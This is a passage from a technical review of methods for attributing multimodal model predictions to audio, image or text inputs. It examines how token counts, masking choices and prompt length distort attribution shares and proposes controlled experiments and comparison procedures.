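They also tried a correction that acts inside the model. After merging the images down to 16 tokens per camera, they added the logarithm of the number of merged tokens to each raw score, so that one token could receive as much attention as the 16 it replaced. This raised π0.5's success rate from 12% to 67.5% without changing the tokens. Correcting for token counts was clearly right here because Zhou and colleagues knew what the attention had been before merging, whereas an ordinary prompt has no earlier attention pattern to restore.

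### Whether vision tokens need as much attention

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) argues that the early layers attend mostly to text because text needs more processing. An image passes through a trained encoder before it reaches the language model, so its tokens arrive with much of their meaning already worked out. A text token starts as an embedding looked up without context and needs many layers of processing in context. This account is nearly the opposite of the dilution explanation, which assumes that image tokens each get little attention because they contain little information.

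Their main model was PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. They replaced the model's internal representations in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4. Doing this for text tokens caused an average divergence of 34.2 from the normal next-word prediction, compared with only 0.2 for image tokens. Apparently, either the image representations had changed little between those layers or the model made little use of them so late.

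A second experiment kept the number of token positions fixed. For each image, the researchers picked eight words from the caption and replaced the image token most similar to each word with the word itself. The replaced positions got more attention in early, middle and late layers. The number of tokens cannot explain that increase, so at least part of the difference in attention between text and image tokens must come from the tokens themselves.

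It is less clear that the need for processing is the reason. Shanbhag and colleagues argue that each position kept its meaning, but the nearest image token may not be very near, because image and text representations occupy quite different regions in these models. The model might also attend to a word simply because it is out of place among image patches. Inserting unrelated words, or patches from another picture, would help distinguish these explanations.

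The experiments used 100–200 samples and fairly small models, and did not include retraining a model to test the explanation. The attention figures also need checking. The average weight per image token peaks at 0.0013, which would add up to 1.33 across the stated 1,024 image tokens, above the maximum possible total of 1.

If the explanation is right, a high MDI partly reflects how well the encoder has already processed the image. The model may still underuse images, as Shanbhag and colleagues believe, but low attention per image token would not be enough to show this. MDI would be high whether the tokens carry too little information or need little further processing, so it cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart.

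### A case where the imbalance did little harm

Unequal token counts do not distort every measurement. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate which training examples most influenced a model's answer. Their method adds up contributions over all positions in the sequence, and image tokens make up about 78% of the positions for chest X-rays and 93% for VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people. They therefore tested whether the images' contributions heavily outweighed the text's.

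One test on VizWiz rescaled the image and text contributions to equal size before combining them. The new ranking of training examples had a correlation of 0.994 with the old one over 60 test cases. The most influential example and the set of the top eight were the same in every case.

Another correction gave image and text tokens equal total weight in an earlier step, where the method estimates how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions, but this made the results worse. To test the method, Yao and colleagues removed the 200 internal features it ranked as most influential and measured how much the model's captions deteriorated. Caption quality fell by 91.3% without the correction, which suggests that the method had found features that matter, but by only 77.8% with the full correction. Partial corrections gave results in between.

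They attribute the small effect of the first correction to overlap between the modalities. Of the 8,192 internal features they tracked, 7,599 were active for both image and text tokens, often in similar proportions. Giving more weight to the text therefore barely changed the direction of the result. They conclude that an imbalance in token counts should not automatically count as bias.

The result is about a ranking of training examples, which can stay the same when the balance between image and text changes. An attention share measures that balance, so the overlap that kept the ranking stable would not stop the share from changing.

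## Telling a counting effect from a real shift towards text

Researchers can avoid correcting for token counts by using a two-player measure, which treats the whole recording or image as one player and the whole text as the other. A longer prompt can then affect the result only if it changes how the model responds or what the researcher puts in place of the missing input.

### Three terms from four scores

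The measure needs the model's score in four situations: with both modalities ($v_{AT}$), with the audio alone ($v_A$), with the text alone ($v_T$) and with neither ($v_0$). Hasić and colleagues split the difference between $v_{AT}$ and $v_0$ into three terms. They use an image and a text, but the formulas are the same for audio:

$$\Phi_A = v_A - v_0, \qquad \Phi_T = v_T - v_0, \qquad \Phi_{AT} = v_{AT} - v_A - v_T + v_0.$$

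The first two terms are what each modality adds by itself, and the interaction term $\Phi_{AT}$ is what the two add together beyond that. Dividing the absolute value of each term by the sum of all three gives the percentages.

In the bell example from the beginning, the audio term is 0.10, the text term 0.30 and the interaction 0.20, or 17%, 50% and 33% of their sum. Splitting the interaction evenly between audio and text gives the audio share of one third calculated earlier. Reporting the interaction separately helps distinguish a model that uses the question to pick out the relevant sounds, which has a large interaction term, from one that ignores the clip, which has none.

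If the prompt grows from 50 tokens to 100 and the four scores stay the same, the three terms also stay the same, because their formulas contain no token count. Splitting and cancellation within the text cannot occur because individual words have no separate values. Four runs cover all the coalitions, so there is no error from sampling them.

In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) derive the same terms from a general index of interaction between players. Their measure, InterSHAP, averages the signed terms over a dataset before taking absolute values, so that random errors from masking can cancel. They tested this on artificial data, using a known formula in place of a trained model. The interaction should have been close to 0% when one modality contained all the information and close to 100% when the answer required both. InterSHAP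 gave 0.0% and 99.7%, while taking absolute values for each sample first gave 1.8% and 96.9%. But averaging first can also cancel real effects. If the audio raises the score on half the questions and lowers it equally on the other half, its average effect is zero.

One of their datasets describes blood cells by 4,000 genes and 140 proteins. The calculation treats each group as one player, although there are nearly 30 times as many genes as proteins. For the common cell types, the gene data contributed most to the model's predictions. The number of genes did not in itself raise their score, but 4,000 genes may well contain more information than 140 proteins. A long prompt may likewise contain more information than a short one, and a two-player measure should reflect that.

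The approach also works for more than two modalities, although each additional one doubles the number of runs. *Lluna* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values over all subsets of modalities and finds that which modality contributes most depends on the task. For example, audio contributed most on the SIMS dataset and text on MOSI.

### What to put in place of the missing modality

The formulas don't define "without the audio", so a researcher could replace the audio with silence or another recording. In the bell question, the other recording might be of a trumpet, because one of the wrong options is a trumpet fanfare. The numbers below are invented, and the text is masked the same way in both columns.

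| | Silence | Trumpet recording |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither original | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Score with the original clip only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Score with the original text only | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Score with both | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Audio term | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Text term | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Interaction term | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Audio share, interaction divided evenly | 33% | 69% |

The audio share doubles although the model, the clip and the prompt are the same. The model can still guess "bell" from the text when it is given silence, but with the trumpet the same text leads it to the wrong option. The answer therefore depends much more on which recording the model is given. Silence is better for testing how the model performs without a recording, and another recording is better for testing whether it can tell recordings apart. Shares from studies that make different choices should not be compared.

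The choice of replacement can also bring prompt length back into the measure. If a researcher replaces every text token with a mask token, a long prompt becomes a long row of mask tokens, which may disturb the model more than a short row and so change $v_A$ and $v_0$. Deleting the text, or always replacing it with the same short neutral sentence, avoids this.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) covers the relevant region of an X-ray and, as a control, an irrelevant one. If both have the same effect, the cover itself is probably disturbing the model. A study of music could similarly silence one second of audio in which nothing relevant happens.

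Instead of using blank inputs, Hasić and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), searches for small, realistic edits to the image and the text that change the model's prediction. The edited pair then serves as the input in which neither the image nor the text is original. The advantage is that the model receives plausible images and sentences, and the result describes what separates its prediction from a nearby alternative.

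However, the search does not have to edit both modalities. If it changes only the text, the image is the same in all four runs, so the image and interaction terms are zero and the text gets 100% of the credit, however much the model relies on the image. The researchers also note that their search guides text edits more directly than image edits, which can affect the references it finds.

The percentages also depend on the scale of the score. Hasić and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted answer's probability to the combined probability of all other answers. In the original bell example, using log-odds would leave audio at 17% but lower text from 50% to 46% and raise interaction from 33% to 37%. The change is small here but can be larger when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

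### A test with known answers

Researchers usually can't check an attribution share, because they don't know how much the model relied on each input. Hasić and colleagues got around this by training classifiers to depend on one modality. Each input paired an image of a coloured handwritten digit with a text record containing a number, and the two were chosen independently. One classifier learned to identify the digit in the image, with 95.4% accuracy, and another learned to identify the number in the text, with 100% accuracy.

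The researchers then applied several attribution measures to 100 inputs for each classifier. A measure was correct on an input if it gave the larger share to the modality the classifier had been trained to use.

| Measure | Image classifier: image share | Right | Text classifier: text share | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28% | 64.6% | 97% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40% |
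| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |

The two measures that treat each modality as a whole were right every time. MM-SHAP, which divides the input into small pieces, gave the text more credit than the image even for the classifier that needed only the image. But KernelSHAP also divides the input into small pieces, and it gave the image slightly more than half the credit for the text classifier, so dividing the input this way does not always favour text.

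The test also does not isolate the number of tokens as the cause of the errors. The researchers did not vary the length of the text record while keeping everything else the same, and the measures differ in how they mask the input and estimate the values. An equal amount of sampling error on both sides cannot fully explain the results, because it pulls shares towards 50% but not past it. For MM-SHAP, something must have added more to the text than to the image. For instance, the text may have had more players, or the model's scores may have changed more when words were masked than when patches were blacked out.

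Both token-level measures moved in the right direction. Between the image classifier and the text classifier, the image share fell from 45.0% to 35.4% with MM-SHAP and from 63.1% to 51.6% with KernelSHAP. With InterSHAP, it fell from 91.2% to 2.0%. MM-SHAP changed by only about 10 percentage points when the model switched completely from relying on images to relying on text.

A small difference in MM-SHAP does not necessarily mean a small difference in reliance. In the music experiment, the audio share differed by two or three points between prompts. On the scale of the digit test, that would be a fifth to a third of the distance between a classifier that uses only the image and one that uses only the text, though the scale probably does not carry over to other models and to audio.

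Hasić and colleagues ran a second test in which the content of the image changed but its size did not. They trained a classifier on digits where a tiny marker in the corner of some images revealed the answer. When the classifier followed the marker, CMA's average image percentage rose from 39.6% to 74.9%. They then ranked predictions by how unusual their attributions were and checked whether this separated predictions based on shortcuts from the rest. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. InterSHAP scored 0.985 on the digits and 1.000 on chest X-rays with a planted hospital marker, compared with 0.438 and 0.360 for MM-SHAP. Each group had at most 15 inputs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

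These are favourable conditions for a two-player measure. The classifiers were designed to be extreme, so the test only shows that the measures can detect extremes. If a model uses both modalities, there is no agreed true share to check a result such as 40% against.

### Longer case descriptions

Hasić and colleagues also applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Each case has a photograph, a written description and five possible answers. The score is the log-odds of the option the model chose. They split the cases into three groups by the word count of the description.

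| Description | Cases | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 15 | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

Description length and text percentage had a moderate rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.012), but with 47 cases the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. The trend does not depend much on how one treats the interaction. If all the terms are positive, dividing the interaction evenly gives image shares of 56%, 44% and 32%.

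The formulas do not use token counts, so splitting and cancellation among the words cannot have produced this trend. This makes it better evidence of a real shift towards text than a similar trend in MM-SHAP would be. But the longer descriptions probably also contain more information, such as the patient's history or test results, and a model that uses this information should rely more on the text. The trend therefore shows little about the effect of adding words without adding facts.

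The three groups also consist of different patients. Doctors may write less about a rash that is easy to recognise, in which case the photograph would matter more for short descriptions because it is more informative. The search for edits could also cause the trend. It has more sentences to change in a longer description, so it might more often find an edit to the text alone, which would give the image no credit. Repeating the analysis with a fixed blank image and a fixed neutral text instead of searched edits would show whether the trend depends on the search.

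Hasić and colleagues took the cases from Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions*. According to Hasić and colleagues, that study also found that models use text over the image as the text supplies more information.

The pattern may not hold for other medical questions. Gu (2025) removed the images from two diagnostic benchmarks. Accuracy dropped sharply on the one based on NEJM cases but hardly at all on the one based on JAMA, another medical journal. Even on 175 NEJM questions that required the image, most models given only the text scored above the 20% expected from guessing.

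### An experiment that would separate the causes

A cleaner test would keep the recording and the question the same and change only the surrounding text. A researcher could compare a short prompt with three longer versions:

- one with neutral filler, such as a passage about an unrelated subject;
- one that asks the same question in more words;
- one with added facts about the recording, using as many tokens as the filler.

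The researcher would score each version with a two-player measure and with a token-level measure such as MM-SHAP. The audio windows should have a fixed length, because otherwise the matching rule would cut the clip differently for each prompt. The researcher should also score only the chosen option, so that a wordier answer can't affect the result. Any questions where the added text changes the model's choice should be reported separately.

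The text shares below are invented to show how one would read the results.

| Prompt | Two-player measure | Token-level measure |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 60% |
| With filler | 50% | 66% |
| Reworded at greater length | 50% | 65% |
| With added facts | 65% | 71% |

The filler raises the token-level text share by six points but does not change the two-player share, which indicates a counting effect. The added facts are as long as the filler, so the further rise in the token-level share from 66% to 71% comes mainly from their content. The same facts raise the two-player text share by 15 points. The digit test suggests that the scales of the two measures can differ several times over, so prompts have to be compared within each measure, not by subtracting one measure from the other.

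If the filler also changed the two-player share, it would not be neutral. It might, for example, distract the model from the recording, which would be a real effect of the longer prompt. Comparing facts with filler is also imperfect, because credit can divide differently within two texts that have the same number of tokens, depending on how the words combine. Adding a condition in which only the number of audio pieces changes would help.

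With 100 text tokens and 100 audio pieces, the token-level measure takes about 2,000 runs per question and prompt for ten random orders, while a two-player measure takes four. Applying a two-player measure to the 858 music questions, with and without the in-context example, would take fewer than 7,000 runs per model. The results could be used to test whether the example really changed how much those models relied on the audio.

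No published study appears to have carried out the whole design, but two have tested parts of it. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, come closest to comparing filler with added facts. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given colour in simple artificial scenes and to reason in writing before answering. The prompt contained one of the following:

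- no description of the scene;
- a list of every object's colour, shape and location;
- the same list without the colours;
- unrelated text with as many tokens as the full list.

The researchers blocked the model's attention to the image at a chosen point in the answer and measured how much accuracy it lost. The model lost none with the full list. It lost some with no description, and about as much or more with the unrelated text or the list without colours. Extra text therefore replaced the image only when it contained the facts the model needed.

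A follow-up question gave a similar result with length controlled even more closely. The preceding reply was 95 tokens long whether it named the objects' colours and shapes or only their shapes. Blocking the image had almost no effect when the reply included the colours, but reduced accuracy when it did not. The results followed the same pattern in a second model, InternVL3-14B.

Osaka and colleagues also replayed the same 64-token opening of an answer under two conditions. Losing access to the image afterwards lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points if the model had been able to attend to the image while reading the question, and by 14 if it had not. A model's dependence on the image can therefore differ even when the words, and so the number of tokens, are the same.

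These experiments support the assumption behind the proposed design, that a model can respond very differently to filler and to facts of the same length. However, they do not measure a counting effect, because they produce no attribution share. They also block only direct attention from the answer to the image, so information the model picked up earlier can still reach the answer.

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of rewording. They collected 540 images with existing questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image, using the original question to different degrees. All 11 models they tested did worse on the new questions, and worst on those written from the image alone. On those, Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, fell from 49.8% to 10.0%.

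The researchers argue that the new wording removed clues that had let models answer from the text, but their own control suggests that this explains only a small part of the fall. Without the images, the six smaller open models they tested could answer only 5–9% of the original questions, so there were few text-only answers to lose. More likely, the new questions were harder. A language model rated the difficulty of those written from the image at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of their answers.

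The new questions therefore differ in content as well as wording, and Singla and colleagues did not control the questions' length. In a true paraphrase test, all versions of a question must have the same answer and be about equally hard with the image present.

### Combining the two kinds of measure

A two-player measure can't show which second of a recording or which part of an image mattered. VTRACE, proposed in *Tracing the Evidence*, uses scores for individual tokens to rank image patches and a two-player measure to find the balance between image and text.

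VTRACE first gives each token a score $u$ based on how its influence spreads through the model's reasoning to its answer. It then replaces the image, the text and both with padding tokens, and measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes each time. This gives a Shapley value for each modality and an image share $s$. Finally, it multiplies every image token's score by

$$\lambda = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} u}{\sum_{\text{image}} u}.$$

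For example, suppose the token scores add up to 2 for the image and 8 for the text, while the two-player image share is 40%. Then $\lambda$ is about 2.67, which raises the image total to 5.33, or 40% of the new sum. If filler raises the text total from 8 to 12 without affecting the two-player share, $\lambda$ rises to 4 and the image still has 40%. Extra text tokens therefore can't change the balance just by raising the text total.

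In one example where a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, seven of VTRACE's ten highest-ranked tokens were image patches, while two earlier methods had none in their top ten. To test rankings more generally, *Tracing the Evidence* removes the highest-ranked tokens and records how quickly the original response becomes less likely, then restores them and records how quickly its likelihood recovers. The rescaling improved the average recovery score from 0.602 to 0.610 and the removal score, where lower is better, from 0.200 to 0.187. These gains are small, and the test evaluates only the order of the tokens, so it doesn't check whether 40% is the right share for the image.

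The formula also works only if both Shapley values are positive. If the image makes the response less likely, $\lambda$ becomes negative and the order of the image tokens is reversed. VTRACE also scores the whole response, including the written reasoning, while keeping the earlier words in place. Once the model has mentioned two dogs in its reasoning, it can predict much of the rest without the picture. In experiments by Osaka and colleagues, blocking the image had little effect after the model had written down the colours it needed, which suggests that this matters. A long response could therefore lower the image share even if the prompt stayed the same.

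Grouping tokens is a compromise between scoring every token and treating each modality as a whole. Pozorski and colleagues group speech by word. They align the recording with its transcript to find where each word begins and ends, then move each boundary to a nearby quiet, steady moment so that silencing one word is less likely to cut into the next. The number of audio pieces then depends on how many words the speaker says, not on the length of the written prompt. If the researcher also divides the text by word, each spoken or written word counts as one player.

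Grouping by word does not remove the counting effect, because adding words to the prompt still adds text players. One broad pattern in Pozorski and colleagues' results did hold after the regrouping. The first positions in the recording received a disproportionate share of the credit with both the original tokens and the word segments.

The method needs a transcript, so it would not work for instrumental music. A researcher could instead group a clip by beats or by annotated sound events. In the bell question, the ringing bell would be one player and the unrelated piano note another, regardless of prompt length.

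## Comparing models and tasks with different prompts

Two models asked the same question about the same clip can still receive different inputs, because each has its own chat template, tokeniser and often default instructions. The models also word their answers differently. Any of these differences can change an attribution share, so a difference in shares between two models does not necessarily mean that one relies more on the audio or image.

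### What differs when the question is the same

| Difference | How it reaches the share |
|---|---|
| Chat template | Its markers and role names become text players unless the researcher holds them fixed |
| Default instructions | They can become text players too, and even when held fixed they can change how the model answers |
| Tokeniser | It splits the same words into more or fewer text players, and under the matching rule this also changes how finely the researcher cuts the audio or image |
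| Length of the answer | A longer answer may contain more words that follow from the question alone |
| Number and size of pieces | They determine how much of a sound or object disappears at once |

The number of text players depends on the tokeniser. In a question that Morais and Fuentes print with its tokens, Qwen-Audio splits the three words "syncopated", "trumpet" and "fanfare" into seven tokens. A tokeniser that kept them whole would produce four fewer text players, and the matching rule would then cut the clip into four fewer pieces. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, avoid this problem by treating each whole word, number or punctuation mark as one player.

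The wording of the answer can matter just as much. In an example from Parcalabescu and Frank, two decoders receive a street photograph and the question "Where is the horse?" BakLLaVA answers "On sidewalk", with an image share of 10%. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral gives an answer that begins "The horse is on a", with an image share of 3%. Suppose both models have an image share of 19% for the word that names the place and 1% for every other word. If we ignore cancellation between words, "On sidewalk" would average 10% and "The horse is on a street" would average 4%. The wording alone could therefore produce most of such a gap.

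### Older encoders and newer decoders

The largest published gap in text share is between encoders and decoders. Parcalabescu and Frank tested six encoders from 2019–2021 on VALSE, and later four decoders. The table gives the average text shares on VALSE and on VQA, a collection of ordinary questions about photographs.

| Model | Type | VALSE | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | Encoder | 42% | 52% |
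| CLIP | Encoder | 51% | not tested |
| ALBEF, four versions | Encoder | 56–62% | 67% (one version) |
| BakLLaVA | Decoder | 88% | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | Decoder | 96% | 97% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | Decoder | 91% | 89% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Decoder | 87% | 85% |

On VALSE, an encoder scored how well one caption matched the picture, while a decoder chose between two captions by answering with a letter. The decoders' longer prompts usually led to 36 image patches instead of 16.

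The VQA column suggests that prompt length is not the main reason for the gap between encoders and decoders. One of the VALSE prompts has 33 words, while the VQA question about the horse has nine, including the phrase that introduces the answer. Yet each decoder's text share differs by at most two percentage points between the two datasets. The tasks and the number of patches also differ, so several effects might have cancelled out, but that would have had to happen in all four models. On VQA, where both encoders and decoders answer short questions, the gap is still at least 18 points.

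Simple splitting would not be enough either. With punctuation, the 33-word prompt comes to roughly 45 tokens. If every token and patch had equal credit, 45 tokens and 36 patches would give a text share of 56%, and a 90% share would take 324 tokens. But credit need not be equal. If neighbouring patches can substitute for one another, cutting the image more finely can reduce its share much further. Running the decoders with both 16 and 36 patches on the same images would show how much this matters.

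The difference in scored output could explain more of the gap between encoders and decoders. An encoder returns a matching score whatever the text contains, but a decoder needs the prompt to indicate that a letter should come next, so the prompt's fixed wording gets credit for the format of the answer. If the image and captions alone gave a text share of 55%, about the encoders' average, the fixed wording would have to receive 78% of all the credit to raise that share to 90%, about the decoders' average. Adding up the existing values for those words separately would show whether it receives that much.

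Another possible cause is the filler used for missing words. LXMERT and ALBEF learned to predict masked words in training and most decoders did not, so the filler may disturb the decoders more. That would inflate their text share on both datasets, which would fit the table. The decoders may well rely more on text than the encoders do, but these scores can't show how much more.

Even among encoders, the ranking by text share can change with the data when token counts are similar. With matching captions for everyday photographs, LXMERT had a text share of 36% and the version of ALBEF tuned to retrieve such photographs had 63%. With random captions, LXMERT's share rose to 63% and ALBEF's fell to 54%, reversing their order. Parcalabescu and Frank used the same measure both times, and random captions should be about as long on average as matching ones.

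### Answers and explanations

In a comparison within each model, Parcalabescu and Frank found that decoders had lower text shares when explaining than when answering. They asked for explanations either after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. The text shares on VQA were:

| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% |
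| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

They rely on the matching rule to exclude longer text as the cause, but equal numbers of pieces do not guarantee that the image's share stays the same. In the horse example, asking BakLLaVA to explain its answer lengthens the prompt from nine words to 21, including the answer it has already given. The matching rule then divides the image into more and smaller patches, which can change the image's credit.

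The rule also does nothing about the length of the output. Because the researchers average each player's values over the output tokens before dropping the signs, opposing values cancel. Suppose there are two text players and one image player:

| | First text player | Second text player | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output token | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Second output token | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
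| Average | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |

Each output token has a text share of 80%, but the two tokens together have a text share of 0.4/0.6, or 67%. An explanation has many more output tokens than a short answer, and a word in the prompt may support some of them and count against others. The text share could then fall even if none of the explanation's words relies less on text. It would rise instead if the signs of the image values varied more than those of the text values. Taking absolute values before averaging would remove this effect.

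Another problem is that the formulas count only the influence of the input. Once the model has written that a man is riding a horse, those words help it predict the next ones, but the formulas leave them out. Suppose that for a late word in an explanation, 50% of the influence comes from the model's own earlier words, 30% from the prompt and 20% from the image. The measured text share would be 60% (30 out of 50), although 80% of the influence came from text.

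A real shift toward the image is still plausible, because BakLLaVA's explanation mentions a rider, several cars and traffic lights, none of which appear in the question. The differences between the models also suggest that the cause isn't purely mechanical. BakLLaVA's text share fell by 24 points when it explained its answer, but mPLUG-Owl3's fell by only two. If longer text lowered the share by about the same amount in every model, it could account for only a small part of BakLLaVA's drop. But the effect may differ between models, because they write explanations of different lengths and their values may cancel to different degrees.

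Qwen-Audio showed an even larger difference between tasks. Its average audio share was 0.73 when Morais and Fuentes asked it to describe clips and 0.23 when they asked it multiple-choice questions. Describing a clip calls for listening, and there are no answer options to reveal its content, but Morais and Fuentes also kept the number of audio pieces from the longer multiple-choice prompt. If the request for a description had ten tokens and the clip had 100 pieces, equal credit for every token and audio piece would give an audio share of 0.91. A fairer comparison would use the same number of audio pieces and text players for both tasks, or a two-player measure.

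### The two music models

MU-LLaMA's audio share was 0.27 higher than Qwen-Audio's when both prompts included the in-context example and 0.26 higher when neither did. This gap is roughly ten times the change from removing the example. MU-LLaMA's lower share was 0.24 above Qwen-Audio's higher one, so MU-LLaMA ranks higher even if only one model's prompt includes the example.

Differences between the tokenisers are also unlikely to explain the gap. Removing the example moved the shares by only two or three points. If the example's tokens counted towards the number of audio windows, removing it also changed that number considerably, perhaps by half. Switching tokenisers would probably change the length of the same English question by a smaller proportion.

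Sampling error could also explain MU-LLaMA's audio share of 47%. When audio and text have equal numbers of pieces, sampling error pulls shares towards 50%. Noise could also produce scattered audio contributions like MU-LLaMA's, in which the negative ones are as strong as the positive. But the noise would have to be very large. If MU-LLaMA's true share were 23%, like Qwen-Audio's, noise would have to add about four times the total true credit to each side to raise the share to 47%. Repeating the estimates with more random orders would show whether sampling error is the cause.

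The models also differ in ways that changing the prompt does not test. They use different audio encoders, and silencing a stretch of audio may disturb one more than the other. They may also word their answers differently, which could affect the comparison because Morais and Fuentes add up raw scores over the whole answer without putting its tokens on the same scale. There is good evidence that the models' order holds when the example is removed, but it has not been tested with a different filler or a common answer format.

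The more accurate model had the lower audio share, which Morais and Fuentes take as a sign that accuracy and modality use are unrelated. Two models are too few to establish that or any other relationship. They had also picked the best and the second-worst model on the benchmark, so a large difference in accuracy was certain. The comparison does support their narrower conclusion that balanced use of audio and text does not guarantee better performance, because one counterexample is enough.

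Comparisons between questions within one model are better evidence of how text share relates to accuracy, and the music experiment found no trend in them. On VALSE, Parcalabescu and Frank found correlations between the two of around 0.02 for most encoders and tasks, and up to 0.12 in rare cases.

### How recent comparisons handle the problem

Pollard and Wray compared six video models on multiple-choice questions and calculated two shares for each. One is the video's share of all the credit. The other compares the average credit of a frame with that of a word in the question and a word in the answer options. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, four of the models had these results:

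| Model | Frames | Video's share of all credit | Video's share per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% |

VideoLLaMA3 relies on the video almost three times as much as VideoLLaMA2 by total credit, but half as much per piece. It received 11 times as many frames, so its video credit is summed over more pieces and, for the per-piece measure, divided by more. The order of the models depends on the measure, so neither measure justifies a ranking. Giving both models the same 16 frames would be a better test, although VideoLLaMA3 would lose an advantage it has in normal use.

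Pollard and Wray also lengthened the prompts by adding wrong options from other questions. The credit per answer word fell, and the shares of the video and the question rose. They conclude that extra options make models depend more on the video. Some of this change may be dilution, because an irrelevant option adds many words that get little credit, which lowers the average per word.

Their accuracy tests give mixed support. With the original answer options, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 26 points on EgoSchema and 20 on LVBench, a set of questions about very long videos. With ten more options, the drops were 40 and 15 points. Dependence on the video seems to have grown on EgoSchema but not on LVBench. However, each test had only 50 or 60 questions, and the added options also reduced the chance of guessing correctly on EgoSchema from one in five to one in 15.

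The study of nine image models by Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues has the most careful controls. Their score, LPB, is high when the question moves the model towards the answer it would give without the image, and low when the image moves it away from that answer. They hold the chat template, the default instructions and the request for a certain answer format fixed, so they measure only the contributions of the question and the image. They score a single answer token, which removes differences in answer length. They also group image tokens into roughly 16 players and use the average value per player for each modality. They keep the sign of each value, which avoids the upward bias from taking absolute values.

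Even with these controls, the measures still depend somewhat on the number of patches and tokens. Under the grouping formula, an image of 5 × 5 patches has 25 players, while one of 6 × 6 patches has nine. Averaging also lets words with no effect lower the text value. If ten text tokens have a total value of 2, their average is 0.2, and adding ten tokens with no effect lowers it to 0.1.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. Regrouping the image into between 12 and about 71 players hardly changed the ranking of questions by LPB, with rank correlations of at least 0.987. When they compared six ways of hiding tokens on 100 questions with Qwen3-VL-4B, the ranking again stayed similar, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.99, but the average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61. Within one model, the score is good for identifying the questions where text dominates, but its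 overall level depends heavily on the masking method.

They decline to rank the models by average LPB, partly because its scale depends on how each model answers without the image. Their results support this decision. On a benchmark whose pictures contradict common sense, Qwen3-VL-4B answers only 53% of the questions correctly, while Molmo2-8B answers 71%, even though Qwen3-VL-4B's lower average LPB (−0.17 compared with −0.07) would suggest that it is less biased towards text. Within each of the nine models, however, lower scores are associated with correct answers.

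The faster, two-player version needs only four runs per question, but it divides each modality's value by that modality's number of tokens. This makes the measure depend on prompt length, which it otherwise would not. The undivided values are better for comparing prompts.

*Stochastic Parrots or True Virtuosos?* (Jensen, Innset Hurum and Christodoulou, 2026) avoids token counts by silencing or swapping the whole audio, the whole video or both. It studies a single model that answers questions about musical performances, and compares the model's results with a baseline that uses only language patterns. The model relied more on audio than on video, but still performed well when either was missing. Because the model and the questions stay the same, this comparison avoids most of the differences listed at the start of this section.

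### When a ranking is safe

A simple formula shows which errors a comparison removes. Let the measured share of model $m$ with prompt $p$ be

$$s_{m,p} = r_{m,p} + a_m + b_p + e,$$

where $r_{m,p}$ is the share that an ideal measure would give, $a_m$ is an error specific to the model, $b_p$ is an error specific to the prompt and $e$ is sampling error. The model's error might come from a strong reaction to silence, and the prompt's error from its number of tokens.

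Comparing two prompts within one model removes $a_m$ but leaves the difference between the prompts' errors, while comparing two models with one prompt removes $b_p$ but leaves the difference between the models' errors. Comparing how much two models change between the same two prompts removes both. By this reasoning, the finding that BakLLaVA's text share fell by 22 points more than mPLUG-Owl3's is more reliable than either model's text share alone. By the same calculation, the music models differed by only one point in how they responded to the example, which is too small to interpret.

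Real errors do not simply add up, especially when shares are close to 0% or 100%. The same filler may also disturb a model more in a long prompt than in a short one. The formula can therefore help researchers choose comparisons, but it can't be used to correct scores.

A ranking of two models is reasonably safe if their score ranges do not overlap as the prompt length, number of pieces and filler vary, and if a two-player measure gives the same order. Otherwise, only changes within each model are worth reporting, and only if the number of pieces stays the same. Even a safe ranking is little guide to the size of the difference. In the digit test by Hasić and colleagues, MM-SHAP ranked an image-only and a text-only classifier correctly but scored them only about ten points apart.

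### A procedure for comparing models

The following steps would make a comparison of audio models much easier to interpret. They apply equally to images.

1. *Use the same prompt text.* Give every model the same question, options and instructions, and let only the chat templates differ. Publish the complete input for each model, with its token count.
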